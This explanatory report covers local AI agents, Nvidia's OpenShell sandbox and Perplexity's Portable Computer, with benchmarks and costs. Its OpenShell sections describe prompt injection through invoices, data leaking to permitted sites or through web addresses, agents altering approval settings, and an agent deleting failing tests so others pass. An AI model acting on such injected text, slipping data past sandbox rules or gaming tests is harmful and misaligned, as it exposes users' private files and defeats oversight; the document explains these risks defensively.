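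Most users will therefore run Muse Spark Open in someone else's data center, so their documents will still go to a provider. Meta names several companies that host the model, including Together AI and Fireworks AI. A customer can switch between them without changing models, which isn't possible with a closed model that only its developer offers.

Meta calls the model "the most capable US open-weight model to date". That claim leaves out Chinese companies, which also release large open-weight models. Meta's examples of local use include fixing bugs in an iPhone app and editing video. These examples show that the model can complete real work on a desktop, but Meta chose the tasks and doesn't report how often the model fails at them.

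### The models in Portable Computer

TechSpot's *Perplexity and Nvidia launch "Portable Computer," a local AI agent* reported in August that users could choose at launch between Qwen 3.8 and Perplexity's own PPLX model, neither of which is among these four. Qwen 3.8 27B is slow on a DGX Spark but strong for its size. In Thinking Machines Lab's comparison, it is the only similar model to beat Inkling 2 Mini on some of the agentic coding tests.

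Perplexity also planned to add Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for each token. It needs about as much memory as Qwen and should generate text several times faster, but it will probably do worse on hard steps because it applies far fewer weights to each token.

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Context | Licence | Status in early December 2026 | Smallest practical machine | Source |
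|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 4 Super | Not found | Not found | Not found | **Announcement only**; due early 2027 | Unknown | NVIDIA |
| Nemotron 3.5 Decision | 8 billion / not found | Not found | Not found | **Announcement only**; due mid-December | Probably an ordinary laptop (estimate) | 凤凰网 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4 billion / 3.4 billion (5.4 with loops) | 1 million tokens | Apache 2.0 | Released | 16 GB graphics card at 3 bits; 24 GB is more comfortable | Unsloth; RigBase |
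| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion / 42 billion | 1 million tokens | Muse Model License | Released | Two 512 GB Mac Studios or eight DGX Sparks | Meta; Delgado |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 27 billion / 27 billion | Not found | Not found | Released; in Portable Computer | 24 GB graphics card at 4 bits | TechSpot |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 30 billion / 3 billion | Not found | OpenMDW-1.1 | Released; planned for Portable Computer | 24 GB graphics card at 4 bits (estimate) | NVIDIA; TechSpot |

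### How far local models trail the cloud

Suppose the translator runs a 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B and compares it with the best model she can rent. The cloud model does better. It is closed, probably much larger, and may run at higher precision. These are separate differences, and she can do something about only two of them, but people often attribute the whole performance gap to one, usually openness.

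Open models lag behind closed ones because companies keep their strongest models to themselves or release the weights later, not because publishing a model's weights makes it worse. In the autumn, for example, Meta released Muse Spark Open shortly after launching Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it wants to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Muse Wonder may also be larger, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the weights. The translator can't close this gap by buying anything and can only wait for better open models.

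The gap between small and large models is easier to see in the Inkling family, because one company made both and planned the same licence for them. Despite its name, Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). That makes it over 22 times the size of Mini, yet the company says Mini comes close to it on PMPP-Hard, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. Mini can't be expected to do the same on factual questions, because a model's knowledge closely follows its total size. A small model is therefore better suited to working on documents the user supplies than to answering questions from memory. A machine with more RAM reduces this gap because it can hold a larger model, such as Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on a 128 GB machine.

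Quantization makes the least difference of the three, at least for Inkling 2 Mini and down to 4 bits. Unsloth ran several compressed versions on the same text and checked how often each one's most likely next token matched that of Unsloth's largest version. The 4-bit version matched 98.0% of the time and a 2-bit version 90.6%. In a 300-token answer, about 6 tokens would differ at 4 bits and 28 at 2 bits. Many of these differences would be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but a wrong digit would make an invoice total incorrect.

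This result makes quantization look less harmful than it generally is. Thinking Machines Lab trained most of Inkling 2 Mini's weights in a 4-bit format from the start, and Unsloth's reference version keeps those weights as they are, so the 4-bit version had little precision to lose. Qwen 3.8 27B may lose more. Agreement on single tokens also doesn't measure how many whole tasks a compressed model fails.

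None of this shows how far open models trail cloud models overall. Thinking Machines Lab's detailed November table compares Inkling 2 Mini with four other open models and no closed one, so a lead in it doesn't show how a model compares with the best cloud systems. Saad-Falcon and Narayan give a broader estimate, putting open models 6 to 12 months behind on most personal tasks. They based this on families such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss, and stronger open and closed models have been released since. It is also hard to tell how much a lag in months affects usefulness, because a year's delay matters more when models improve quickly.

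Their better-known figure is that local models can correctly answer 88.7% of chat and reasoning questions. The group ran more than a million queries, drawn from real conversations and exam-style tests, through over 20 local models with at most 20 billion active parameters. A question counted if any of the models got it right, so to match that figure a user would have to know in advance which model to ask, which nobody does. The best single model answered 71.3% correctly in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. That is fast progress, but it leaves more than a quarter of the questions for a stronger model.

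All of these were also single questions with single answers, whereas an agent has to get a long series of steps right. If each of the translator's 40 rounds succeeds 99.5% of the time, and any failure ruins the job, the agent finishes 82% of its jobs. At 98% per round, it finishes only 45%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the actual drop is probably smaller, but a small difference between two models in chat can still become a large one in agent work. This fits Saad-Falcon and Narayan's finding that local models have nearly caught up in chat and simple retrieval, while cloud models still lead in coding and in operating a web browser. Perplexity's Nate Kupp acknowledged at the launch of Portable Computer that some complex tasks may still need a model in the cloud, according to TechSpot.

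The harness can make up some of the difference by dividing the work into simpler tasks. In an earlier project called Minions, the Stanford group found that small local models failed when given long documents and instructions with many steps. The group then had a cloud model split each job into simple questions about short passages. Local models answered those in parallel, and the cloud model combined the answers. The system reached 97.9% of the accuracy of GPT-4o, a leading cloud model in 2024, at less than a fifth of the cost. The translator could get part of this benefit without a cloud model by asking her agent to process one month of receipts at a time.

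## OpenShell: how it limits what an agent can do

Even a good agent gets some steps wrong. OpenShell limits how much damage a wrong step can do, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

OpenShell's central idea is to keep the limits outside the agent's process (the running copy of its program). Many safeguards are part of the harness or are just sentences that the model reads, so anything that can alter the harness or mislead the model can also bypass them. OpenShell instead has the operating system and separate programs, which the agent can't edit, enforce the limits. In its launch post, Nvidia compares this to browser tabs, where the browser prevents a web page from reading other tabs, whatever code the page contains. Nvidia says the agent can't override the rules "even if compromised", but this holds only if the sandbox has no serious flaws.

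### Prompts, pop-ups, containers and virtual machines

The translator could tell the agent in her request not to delete or upload anything, and the model would usually comply. But her request is only part of the text in the model's context, and the model can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. An invoice from a stranger could contain instructions for the agent to do something else, an attack known as prompt injection.

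Many harnesses also pause and ask for approval before a risky action. Ordinary code enforces the pause, so it is more reliable than an instruction in a prompt. But a job with 40 rounds can produce dozens of questions, and after the first ten the user will probably click "yes" without reading. This code is also part of the agent's own software, and an agent with free access to the disk may be able to change the settings that control these pauses.

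A container gives a program its own set of files, but the program shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. By default, a program in an ordinary container can usually contact any address on the internet, so the container does little to stop it from uploading the files it was given, though it does protect the files outside. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes it harder for a program to escape, but an agent inside one that has a network connection can upload a bank statement just as easily.

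OpenShell can run the agent in a container made with Docker or Podman, or in a small virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's June 2026 developer guide. It then adds rules about files, system functions, network addresses and passwords.

### Origin and current version

Nvidia released OpenShell in March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Inkling 2 Mini also uses. Nvidia released NemoClaw at the same time, a package that sets up an always-on assistant called OpenClaw inside an OpenShell sandbox. Existing coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can also run in OpenShell without changes to their code.

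On September 28, Nvidia announced that OpenShell was broadly available as part of a larger safety platform (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). The platform's other main part, Sentry, is an optional monitor that runs on a separate Nvidia BlueField-4 processor and can cut off an agent within milliseconds. BlueField processors are for servers, so only OpenShell would apply on the translator's laptop.

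In November, Nvidia contributed OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a nonprofit that looks after open source software for data centers. The project joined at the foundation's entry level, which is confusingly also named "Sandbox". Hundreds of organizations had used OpenShell by then, according to *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026). The site menu above CNCF's *Building secure AI agent infrastructure with OpenShell* (2026) describes projects at the Sandbox level as experimental and "not yet widely tested in production". Both descriptions may be accurate, since an organization can try software without depending on it, but the foundation's is the better guide to the project's maturity.

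The current version is 0.1.7, dated November 3 in *NVIDIA OpenShell*, a page in Agent Security Index's directory of security tools. The 0.1 series added what NVIDIA calls "new isolation primitives", so some details below, which come from guides to earlier versions, may have changed.

### How the agent reads a file

Suppose the translator runs her agent on a Linux machine and copies the tax folder into a sandbox. A program called the gateway runs on her machine, stores the policy and creates the sandbox. A second program, the supervisor, starts inside the sandbox before the agent does.

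The supervisor carries out most of the steps that restrict file access at this point. It opens the folders listed in the policy, starts a new process and removes that process's administrator rights. The process then passes the list of folders to the kernel through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. The agent starts only after this. A process can't lift Landlock limits once they apply, and every program it starts inherits them.

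Now the model outputs a request for the January bank statement. The harness calls the kernel to open the file, and the kernel checks that it is in a permitted folder, then gives the harness the contents. If the model instead outputs a request for a file outside the permitted folders, such as a stored password, the kernel blocks access and returns an error message, which the harness adds to the text. The model may then try another method, such as a short Python script that opens the same file. The kernel blocks that too, because the limits also apply to any program the agent starts.

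Inside the container, the agent can see only the files that the translator copied in and the system files it needs. Landlock then restricts what the agent can do with those files.

Opening a file is a system call, a request that a program makes to the kernel. Other system calls start programs or send data. A second Linux feature, seccomp, filters these calls and refuses those on a blocked list. OpenShell's list includes calls that attach new disks or read another program's memory, because a program could use them to get around the other limits. The user can't switch the filter off. One small drawback is that a coding agent in the sandbox probably can't use a debugger, because debuggers rely on a blocked call (`ptrace`) to look inside a running program.

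### How the agent contacts a website

Next, the agent needs this year's deduction rules from the tax authority's website. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes the checks in enough detail to follow the request:

1. The agent starts a small program that tries to connect to the site. The sandbox has its own network with a single way out, which leads to OpenShell's proxy, a program that passes on network traffic. A program that ignores the proxy settings still ends up there.
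2. The proxy asks the kernel which program is calling. The first time a program connects, the proxy records a fingerprint of its file, and if the file changes later, the proxy refuses the connection.
3. The proxy looks for a policy entry that matches the site, the port number and the program. If there is none, it blocks the connection and lists the request for the user to approve or ignore.
4. If there is a match, the proxy looks up the site's numeric address. It rejects addresses on the private network, such as an office database, unless the policy names that machine.
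5. If the policy asks for inspection, the proxy decrypts the request and checks its method and path. The method shows whether the request fetches something (`GET`) or sends something (`POST`), and the path shows which page it concerns.
6. The proxy forwards the request.

Without inspection, the proxy skips the fifth step, and once it has allowed the connection, the program can send anything through it.

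The fingerprint shows that a program hasn't changed since its first connection, but not that the program was trustworthy to begin with. NVIDIA says in the launch post that OpenShell also stops an agent from running a program that nobody has reviewed, but the controls described in the later guides look narrower. A coding agent has to run code it has just written, and the policy mainly limits what that code can reach.

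NVIDIA's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, a tutorial for version 0.1.2, includes a simple test. The reader runs Pi, a coding agent, with a local model and a policy that permits only one network address, the model server's. When asked to summarize example.com, Pi reports a connection error, and the log records that OpenShell blocked the request. The reader then adds a GitHub address to the permitted list, and Pi can fetch a page from it without restarting. The test confirms that the rules work for ordinary requests, but it doesn't cover an agent or attacker trying to get around them.

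### Keys the agent can use without seeing them

Agents often need a password or access key for an online service. If the password or key is in the sandbox, the agent can copy it into a file or send it to the wrong site.

OpenShell instead gives the agent a placeholder string, which the agent puts in its request as if it were the key. As the request goes out, OpenShell replaces the placeholder with the real key, but only if the user has authorized the destination address for that key. Anyone else who receives the placeholder can't log in with it.

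The agent can still do anything the key allows at the authorized address. If the key allows deleting code repositories on GitHub, the agent can delete them unless a network rule blocks that kind of request. Giving the agent a key with few permissions, such as a read-only key, is therefore safer.

### Which rules can change while the agent runs

The table follows Nvidia's documentation for version 0.1.7.

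| What the rule limits | What enforces it | Can it change in a running sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Files and folders | Landlock | No, the user has to create a new sandbox |
| System calls and administrator rights | seccomp and an account without such rights | No, the user has to create a new sandbox |
| Network addresses | The proxy | Yes |
| Keys for online services | Placeholders, which OpenShell replaces | Yes, but the agent must restart to see a newly added key |

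This division mostly follows from how the parts work. Linux lets a process tighten its own Landlock limits but never loosen them, so the translator can't give a running agent access to another folder. The network rules are in the proxy, outside the agent's process, so OpenShell can replace them at any time.

Changeable network rules are convenient, but they tend to become more permissive. When the user approves a new site, the approval stays in force until she deletes the sandbox, even if the sandbox restarts. After a month of approvals, the actual policy may allow much more than the one she wrote. The agent can also propose changing a rule that blocks it, and the user then has to judge a request that the model wrote. Approval pop-ups have the same weakness, though these requests are far less frequent.

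### A policy for one repository

In the format of NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, which dates from April 2026, a policy for Delgado's coding agent, which may work on only one project, would look roughly like this:

```yaml
version: 1

filesystem_policy:          # fixed at creation
  read_only:                # system programs and libraries
    - /usr
    - /lib
    - /etc
    - /proc
    - /dev/urandom
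  read_write:
    - /sandbox              # the copied repository
    - /tmp                  # temporary files
    - /dev/null

landlock:                   # fixed at creation
  compatibility: hard_requirement  # refuse to start without file limits

process:                    # fixed at creation
  run_as_user: sandbox      # not an administrator
  run_as_group: sandbox

network_policies:           # can change while running
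  local_model:
    endpoints:
      - host: host.openshell.internal  # the programmer's own machine
        port: 8000                     # the model's server
        protocol: rest                 # inspect each request
        enforcement: enforce           # block, don't only log
        access: read-write             # a prompt is data sent to the server
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/node      # the program that runs the agent
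```

The agent can edit only one project because the programmer copies only that project into `/sandbox` when creating the sandbox. The file doesn't specify the repository. The copying command skips any file that the project's `.gitignore` list excludes. Programmers often list files with passwords there, so this should keep some secrets out of the agent's reach.

The policy can't block all network access, because the agent has to reach its model. With a local model, the one permitted address is on the programmer's own machine. With a cloud model, this entry would name the provider, and the agent would send the code there. In the tutorial for version 0.1.2, the network entry is nearly the same but is in a separate file, a "provider profile", which the user attaches to the sandbox.

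The last line gives Node access because that program runs JavaScript, the language Pi is written in. The permission probably covers anything else that Node runs, including the project's own test scripts. Those scripts could then contact the model's server, which seems harmless, but they could also contact any other site the programmer permitted for Node.

Many projects also download packages of other people's code before their tests can run, and those downloads fail under this policy. The programmer can install the packages while preparing the sandbox, which keeps the policy strict, or permit the package site. Nvidia's sample policy permits npm, the main package site for JavaScript, without inspection. People with an npm account can also upload packages, so data could leave the sandbox that way.

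### Where the rules stop helping

Permitted websites are the hardest part to control. Suppose the translator lets her agent use a forum where tax advisers answer questions. A prompt injection in an invoice could lead the agent to post her bank statements there. To the proxy, this would look like an approved program contacting an approved site. NVIDIA warns users about this and treats every permitted address as a possible way for data to leak.

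Read-only access helps because the proxy then lets through only requests that fetch things, and posting to a forum normally takes a `POST`. But an agent can still send out text, such as an account number, by including it in a web address it requests. A policy can also restrict which paths an agent may request and what may follow the question mark in an address. That works for a program that always needs the same few pages, but nobody can list in advance the pages an agent will need for research.

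The default settings in the June guide were also weaker than a user might expect. The proxy didn't inspect requests to permitted sites unless the policy required it. Even then, it started in audit mode, which blocks sites that aren't on the list but only logs forbidden requests to permitted sites and still forwards them. Nvidia recommends starting in this mode, because an untested rule can break the agent's work, and switching to blocking once the log looks right. Until the user switches, forbidden requests can still leak data to permitted sites.

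A policy can easily permit more than a task needs, and the Pi tutorial's does so in two ways. To let the agent read one page about OpenShell, the reader allows access to GitHub's entire site for raw files, so Pi can read public files from any project there, as NVIDIA points out. The tutorial also grants read-write access, although read-only access is enough to read a page. Write access probably does little harm on a site that only serves files, but someone may copy the same lines for a site that accepts uploads.

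OpenShell's file rules control where an agent may write but don't check the content of its edits, so they can't prevent harmful changes inside the permitted folder. For example, OpenShell will allow a coding agent to delete a failing test so that the rest pass, or to add a security hole to a file it may edit.

Pi works on a copy of the project, and its changes stay in the sandbox until the user downloads them, so the original survives even if the agent ruins the copy. The danger comes when the programmer runs the downloaded code outside the sandbox with all of their own permissions, so they need to read the changes first. The translator faces a milder risk. Her original statements are safe, but sandbox rules won't detect a wrong figure that the agent puts in the spreadsheet.

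Some policies are so broad that they hardly restrict anything. OpenShell rejects the most extreme ones, such as write access to the entire disk, but accepts others that are nearly as broad. The pattern `/**` in the list of programs lets every program use a site that the user meant for only one program. With the setting `access: full`, the proxy inspects each request to a site but allows all of them. If the policy makes system folders writable, the agent can replace the programs in them.

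A strict policy can also fail to take effect. Landlock needs Linux kernel 5.13 (released in 2021) or later. By default, if Landlock isn't available, OpenShell starts the sandbox without the file limits and records a serious warning in its log. It also skips any listed folder that it can't open. The `hard_requirement` line in the sample policy makes the sandbox refuse to start instead. That is the better setting for a folder of bank statements, because few people would check the log and see the warning if the program seemed to be working.

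### What enforces the rules on Windows

Windows has neither Landlock nor seccomp, so OpenShell needs other ways to limit agents there. This matters for Portable Computer because the beta that Nvidia promised in December is for Perplexity's Windows app.

The older approach is to run Linux inside Windows. Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL 2) is a virtual machine with a real Linux kernel, so Landlock and seccomp can work inside it. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* from April 2026 called this approach "experimental" and listed it only for PCs with x86 processors, the kind Intel and AMD make. RTX Spark laptops, which came out six months later, have Arm processors. On a Mac, OpenShell also relies on a Linux virtual machine, which Docker provides.

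A sandbox inside a virtual machine suits a coding agent, which needs little more than files and a command line. It is less suitable for an agent that has to work with the user's Windows programs, because those run outside the virtual machine. Windows itself then has to enforce the rules.

In mid-2026, Microsoft announced a system for this called Microsoft eXecution Containers (MXC). NVIDIA's *Build Personal AI Agents on Windows PCs with New Tools* (2026) describes it as a policy layer. MXC defines how to isolate an agent, and existing Windows security features enforce that isolation. OpenShell for Windows is built on MXC, so a user's rule would pass from OpenShell to MXC, and Windows would block the forbidden action. OpenShell itself would add tools for writing and managing policies, control over which model the agent uses, and a feature that obscures personal information.

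The post is unclear about how much of this was ready. Its subtitle says that sandboxing on native Windows "is now available", but the text says the two companies are still working on OpenShell for Windows. Most likely, MXC came first and OpenShell was to follow. Perplexity's promised beta suggests that OpenShell was usable on Windows by December, but Nvidia's documentation does not show a finished Windows release.

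Much of what is known about OpenShell's security therefore doesn't apply to the Windows version. The Linux guides explain what happens when a file rule can't apply and which system calls the filter blocks. The Windows post doesn't name the Windows features that do the same jobs, so a buyer can't yet compare the two versions. An owner of an RTX Spark laptop can install Ubuntu to get the Linux version, but Ubuntu on those laptops is experimental.

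### What happened to the privacy router

At launch, NVIDIA described a "privacy router" in OpenShell that seemed made for products like Portable Computer. It would keep sensitive text on the device by using a local model, and use a cloud model only when the policy allowed it. The router would choose the model according to the user's rules on privacy and cost, even if the agent selected a different one.

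The documentation from May still mentioned "privacy routing", and NVIDIA listed control over model requests as one of OpenShell's four layers of protection. The June guide shows how this layer worked. The agent sent every model request to a made-up address, `inference.local`. OpenShell intercepted the request, added the provider's key and passed it to the model the user had chosen. The agent never saw the key and couldn't switch providers.

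This is useful, but it does less than the launch post described. The user sets one destination for all requests. The June guide, which is meant to cover every security setting, lists none for how sensitive a text is or how much a request may cost. The translator could have sent all her requests to a local model or all of them to a cloud model, but she couldn't have set this layer to keep bank statements on the device while sending general tax questions to the cloud.

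By November, the overview no longer listed the layer. For version 0.1.7, Nvidia lists protection of keys instead and relies on the network rules to restrict which model providers an agent can contact. An undated Nvidia post on OpenShell's design names three main parts, none of which is a privacy router.

In NemoClaw, many new setups let the agent contact its model provider directly, using a placeholder for the key, while some still use `inference.local`, according to NVIDIA's October release notes. In both cases, the user chooses the provider and OpenShell protects the key. The current overview doesn't describe any feature that reads a request and decides whether it is too private for the cloud, so an app that offers this has to do it itself. Portable Computer asks for permission and lets the user decide.

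### Weaknesses in OpenShell itself

Moving the rules out of the agent's process protects them from mistakes in the agent. But OpenShell is a large program, and a bug in it can weaken every policy that depends on it. OpenShell also changes fast. NVIDIA (2026) announced version 0.0.37 in a post on X on May 11, and by late November the documentation listed version 0.0.116 and eight releases in the 0.1 series.

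Some of the changes tightened security. According to Agent Security Index, from version 0.1.6 on, the gateway starts only if the user has set up a way to check who is connecting, and version 0.1.7 updated some outside components with known weaknesses. Someone who installed OpenShell in the spring and never updated it has neither improvement.

A user who installs OpenShell directly can check its version and update it. When it comes built into another company's app, that company decides which version its customers run and how soon they get a fix.

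## Perplexity's Portable Computer and its use of OpenShell

Portable Computer is one of those apps. Perplexity released it for Linux on August 25, 2026, and for Windows about three weeks later. It already had its own sandbox when Nvidia announced the OpenShell beta on December 1. Delgado doesn't explain whether OpenShell will replace that sandbox or add to it, so it is hard to tell how much the beta would change for someone like the translator.

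### Perplexity's other "Computers"

Perplexity sells several agents with nearly the same name. The main difference between them is where the model runs.

The original Perplexity Computer came out in February 2026 and runs in Perplexity's cloud. Fortune (2026) compared it to a version of OpenClaw, the always-on assistant, for people who aren't experts. Perplexity Computer splits long jobs into pieces and gives each to a separate subagent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent*. Customers pay for its work in credits.

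Personal Computer followed in April. It gave the cloud agent access to files and apps on the customer's Mac, but the main model still ran in the cloud.

Hybrid Compute, launched on September 1, moved part of the work to the Mac. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a cloud model that plans the job, does the web research and sends any step involving private files to a smaller model on the Mac. Portable Computer also combines local and cloud models, but it starts on the device and sends hard work to the cloud.

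On October 20, Perplexity added a local mode to its Mac app. Voorhees writes in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* that the model and agent can work entirely on the Mac, even offline, and use the cloud only with the user's approval. This is essentially Portable Computer's design on Apple hardware. However, the Mac app uses different models, either Qwen 3.6 or PPLX Pro, a version of Qwen 3.6 that Perplexity trained further, so Perplexity's test results for Portable Computer don't apply to Macs.

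| Product | Released in 2026 | Where a task starts | Where the model runs | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | February | Cloud | Cloud | No special hardware |
| Personal Computer | April | Cloud | Cloud, with access to local files | Mac |
| Portable Computer | August 25 (Linux), mid-September (Windows) | Device | Device; cloud with permission | Nvidia graphics card with 24 GB, or DGX Spark |
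| Hybrid Compute | September 1 | Cloud | Cloud, with private steps on the device | Mac with an Apple chip |
| Local mode for Macs | October 20 | Device | Device; cloud with permission | Mac with an Apple chip, 36 GB recommended |

### A harness for a small model

At the launch of Portable Computer, Perplexity demonstrated a job much like the translator's. The agent, running on a DGX Spark, went through a folder of US tax forms and investment documents and flagged unnecessary fees. The counter for credits used stayed at zero.

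A patient user could build a similar system from free parts, but Portable Computer installs them all together, and the Windows version downloads the model with one click. Users can also use their own model and server, according to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity’s new local-first AI runs on your PC*.

Perplexity argues that a small model needs a different harness from a large one. Developers usually design harnesses for the strongest cloud models, which can handle long instructions and dozens of tools. According to Nuñez, Perplexity found that Qwen 3.8 27B starts to struggle beyond about 100,000 tokens of context, although its advertised limit is 260,000.

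The translator's job shows how quickly 100,000 tokens can run out. Her documents take up 50,000. Suppose a large harness adds 10,000 tokens of standing instructions and 20,000 of tool descriptions. If the model then writes 12,000 tokens over 40 rounds, the total is 92,000, and a second folder would push it well past the limit. If the instructions and tool descriptions took only 5,000 tokens, the total would be 67,000. (The harness figures here are illustrative, since Perplexity's exact numbers aren't in the press accounts.)

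Perplexity therefore kept the standing instructions short and gave the model only a few basic tools. Everything else is in "skills", each a set of instructions and tools for one kind of work. The harness loads a skill when a task needs it and removes it afterward. The translator's agent might load a spreadsheet skill near the end of the job, so the skill's instructions would take up no room while the model was reading receipts.

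The connectors for online services needed a similar change. Many agents connect to a service like Gmail through an MCP server, a program that follows a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server provides a description of every function the service offers, and many harnesses put all of these descriptions into the model's context. Perplexity turned its popular connectors, including those for Gmail and GitHub, into compact command-line tools. The model can then find a user's messages from her bank by writing a short command.

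The Windows version lets users add local MCP servers for desktop apps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows, but only for RTX GPUs*. If the harness loads all their tool descriptions at once, connecting several apps could use up some of the context space that Perplexity freed.

The harness also has what Perplexity calls self-verification hooks, which monitor the health of a task. A hook is ordinary code that runs automatically at a set point, such as after each tool call. It could detect that the agent had run the same failing command five times or that the promised spreadsheet didn't exist, but it couldn't easily detect a wrong figure in the spreadsheet.

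A short context also helps on a 24 GB card because, as HotHardware warned, Qwen 3.8 27B leaves little memory for context. If a quarter of the model's layers keep a full context cache, 100,000 tokens bring total memory use to about 23.6 GB, so the card would fill up at about the same context length at which the model starts to perform worse.

### The sandbox it already had

Portable Computer's harness runs its tools in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. The sandbox is always on, and if it isn't available, the harness disables itself rather than run tools unprotected. Nuñez contrasts this with open source harnesses that by default run commands with all of the user's permissions.

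Perplexity's sandbox is stricter on this point than OpenShell's default on Linux, which lets OpenShell start without file limits if the kernel can't provide them. If Perplexity replaced its sandbox with OpenShell and kept that default, users could lose a protection they already have. Perplexity would more likely choose the strict setting, and the Windows version of OpenShell relies on different system features anyway.

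It is less clear what Perplexity's sandbox lets the agent do. Amanda Caswell, who covered the launch for Tom's Guide, wanted more detail about what the agent can access and how the app controls those permissions. Perplexity's Jon Staff said the Mac version uses Apple's built-in Seatbelt framework for sandboxing. The accounts of the Linux and Windows versions don't specify which mechanism they use.

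OpenShell could fill this gap, because its limits come from a written policy that a user or an outside expert can read. It could also keep the agent from seeing the keys for Gmail or Slack. But these are general features of OpenShell. Perplexity might let users see and edit the policy, or it might include one fixed policy that nobody sees. In that case, the translator would still be trusting Perplexity's choices, though a different program would enforce them.

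Another open question is how much of the app will run inside OpenShell. If only the tools do, the main app can still send text to a cloud model, and no OpenShell rule will apply. If the whole app does, a policy that doesn't allow connections to Perplexity's servers would block cloud models even if the translator clicked "allow" by mistake. That policy would also block Perplexity's web search, so many people wouldn't want it. Delgado's statement that Portable Computer "is enabling OpenShell" fits either design.

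The beta is only for Windows, which is a little surprising because Portable Computer started on Linux and OpenShell's Linux version is better documented. DGX Spark owners have no promised date for access.

Hermes Agent, a competing local agent harness, got OpenShell in October, before Portable Computer did, according to Rastogi. So OpenShell won't by itself make Portable Computer safer than its rivals.

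### How well the harness works

Perplexity compared its harness with Hermes and Pi, the coding agent from Nvidia's OpenShell tutorial. Its main test, the Local Knowledge Work Bench, has 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. All three harnesses used Qwen 3.8 27B, so the model can't explain any differences in their results. Perplexity then reran its own harness with PPLX 27B, a version of Qwen it had trained further to work with that harness.

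TechSpot reported the scores for this test and two others:

| Test | Portable Computer | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | 82.6%; 85.4% with PPLX 27B | 77.6% | 74.0% |
| BrowseComp | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

On the 53 tasks, the choice of harness made a difference of up to 8.6 percentage points, while the extra training added only 2.8. The extra training also raised token use by 30%, from 520,000 to 678,000. On the user's own machine, the additional tokens take time to process but don't cost money. TechSpot doesn't specify whether the token figures are per task, but they probably are, because 520,000 tokens over 53 tasks would be under 10,000 each, too few for serious research.

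These differences are small for such a short test. Each task is worth about 1.9 points, so Portable Computer's lead over Pi is less than three tasks. If tasks were scored only as pass or fail, chance would typically move a score by about five points. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because all three harnesses faced the same tasks. The 2.8-point difference for PPLX 27B is about one and a half tasks and could easily be luck.

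A larger problem is that Perplexity wrote the tasks. It presumably chose work that it wants its product to do well, and may have adjusted the harness while watching the scores. Even an honest team that adjusts its product until the test results look good will tend to get better results on that test than on new work. The results are fair evidence that the smaller harness suits a small model on tasks of this kind, but they don't show that the translator's agent would get 83% of her jobs right.

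Perplexity has a much clearer lead on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. But an agent's score on that test depends heavily on its search engine, and search is Perplexity's main business. Pi's 13.9% on ParseBench-100 may likewise reflect its origins as a coding tool with few built-in features for reading documents. These two tests therefore support Perplexity's argument about harness design less well than the scores suggest, though it doesn't matter to a customer which part of the package produces a good result.

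### How cloud escalation works

Suppose the translator's agent has matched all her receipts and reaches the question about her home office. Escalation then goes roughly like this:

1. The local model works on the question and judges that it can't answer reliably. The translator doesn't have to write routing rules or choose a privacy mode beforehand.
2. The app asks her for permission to send this step to a cloud model.
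3. If she agrees, the app sends the step to one of the stronger models that Perplexity offers. This uses credits.
4. The cloud model's answer comes back to the harness, which adds it to the context.
5. The local model continues with the rest of the job.

If she refuses, the local model presumably has to do its best or leave the question open.

The later steps happen only if the model first detects that it needs help. If it misreads a date and puts an invoice in the wrong tax year, it will probably carry on without detecting the mistake, and the translator will never see a request.

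Permission requests are also awkward when nobody is there to answer them. The Windows version can run recurring tasks on a schedule. If a job that starts at 3 a.m. needs a cloud model, it has to wait until morning, continue without one, or rely on permission the user gave earlier.

Perplexity measured the benefit of escalation on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test in which agents solve problems by typing commands. Qwen 3.8 27B alone completed 59.6% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5, a large cloud model from Anthropic, completed 82.4%. When the local model could consult Opus, it completed 73.0%, so escalation closed nearly three-fifths of the gap.

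This result is more convincing than the knowledge-work result, because Perplexity didn't write the test and its local product scored clearly lower than the cloud. But an automated test can't wait for someone to click a button, so the local model presumably had permission to consult Opus from the start. A user who turned down half the requests would probably score between 59.6% and 73.0%.

Using the adviser modestly reduced the estimated cost of a task, from $0.65 with Opus throughout to $0.415 (64% of the full price), but the success rate was also lower. Per completed task, the cost was $0.57 with the adviser and $0.79 with Opus alone.

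It may be cheaper to run every task locally, then rerun only the failures with Opus. About 40% of tasks would need the second attempt, at an average cost of $0.26 across all tasks. Even if those harder tasks cost $1 each in the cloud, the average would be $0.40, still slightly less than with the adviser. The success rate should be at least as high as with Opus alone. But this works only if the user can tell which tasks failed. A programmer can often find out by running the project's tests, but the translator would have to check the receipts herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

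### When the machine pays for itself

Nvidia's list price for a DGX Spark is $4,699. If each task would otherwise cost $0.65 in the cloud, and local work were free, the machine would pay for itself after about 7,200 tasks:

$4,699 ÷ $0.65 = 7,229

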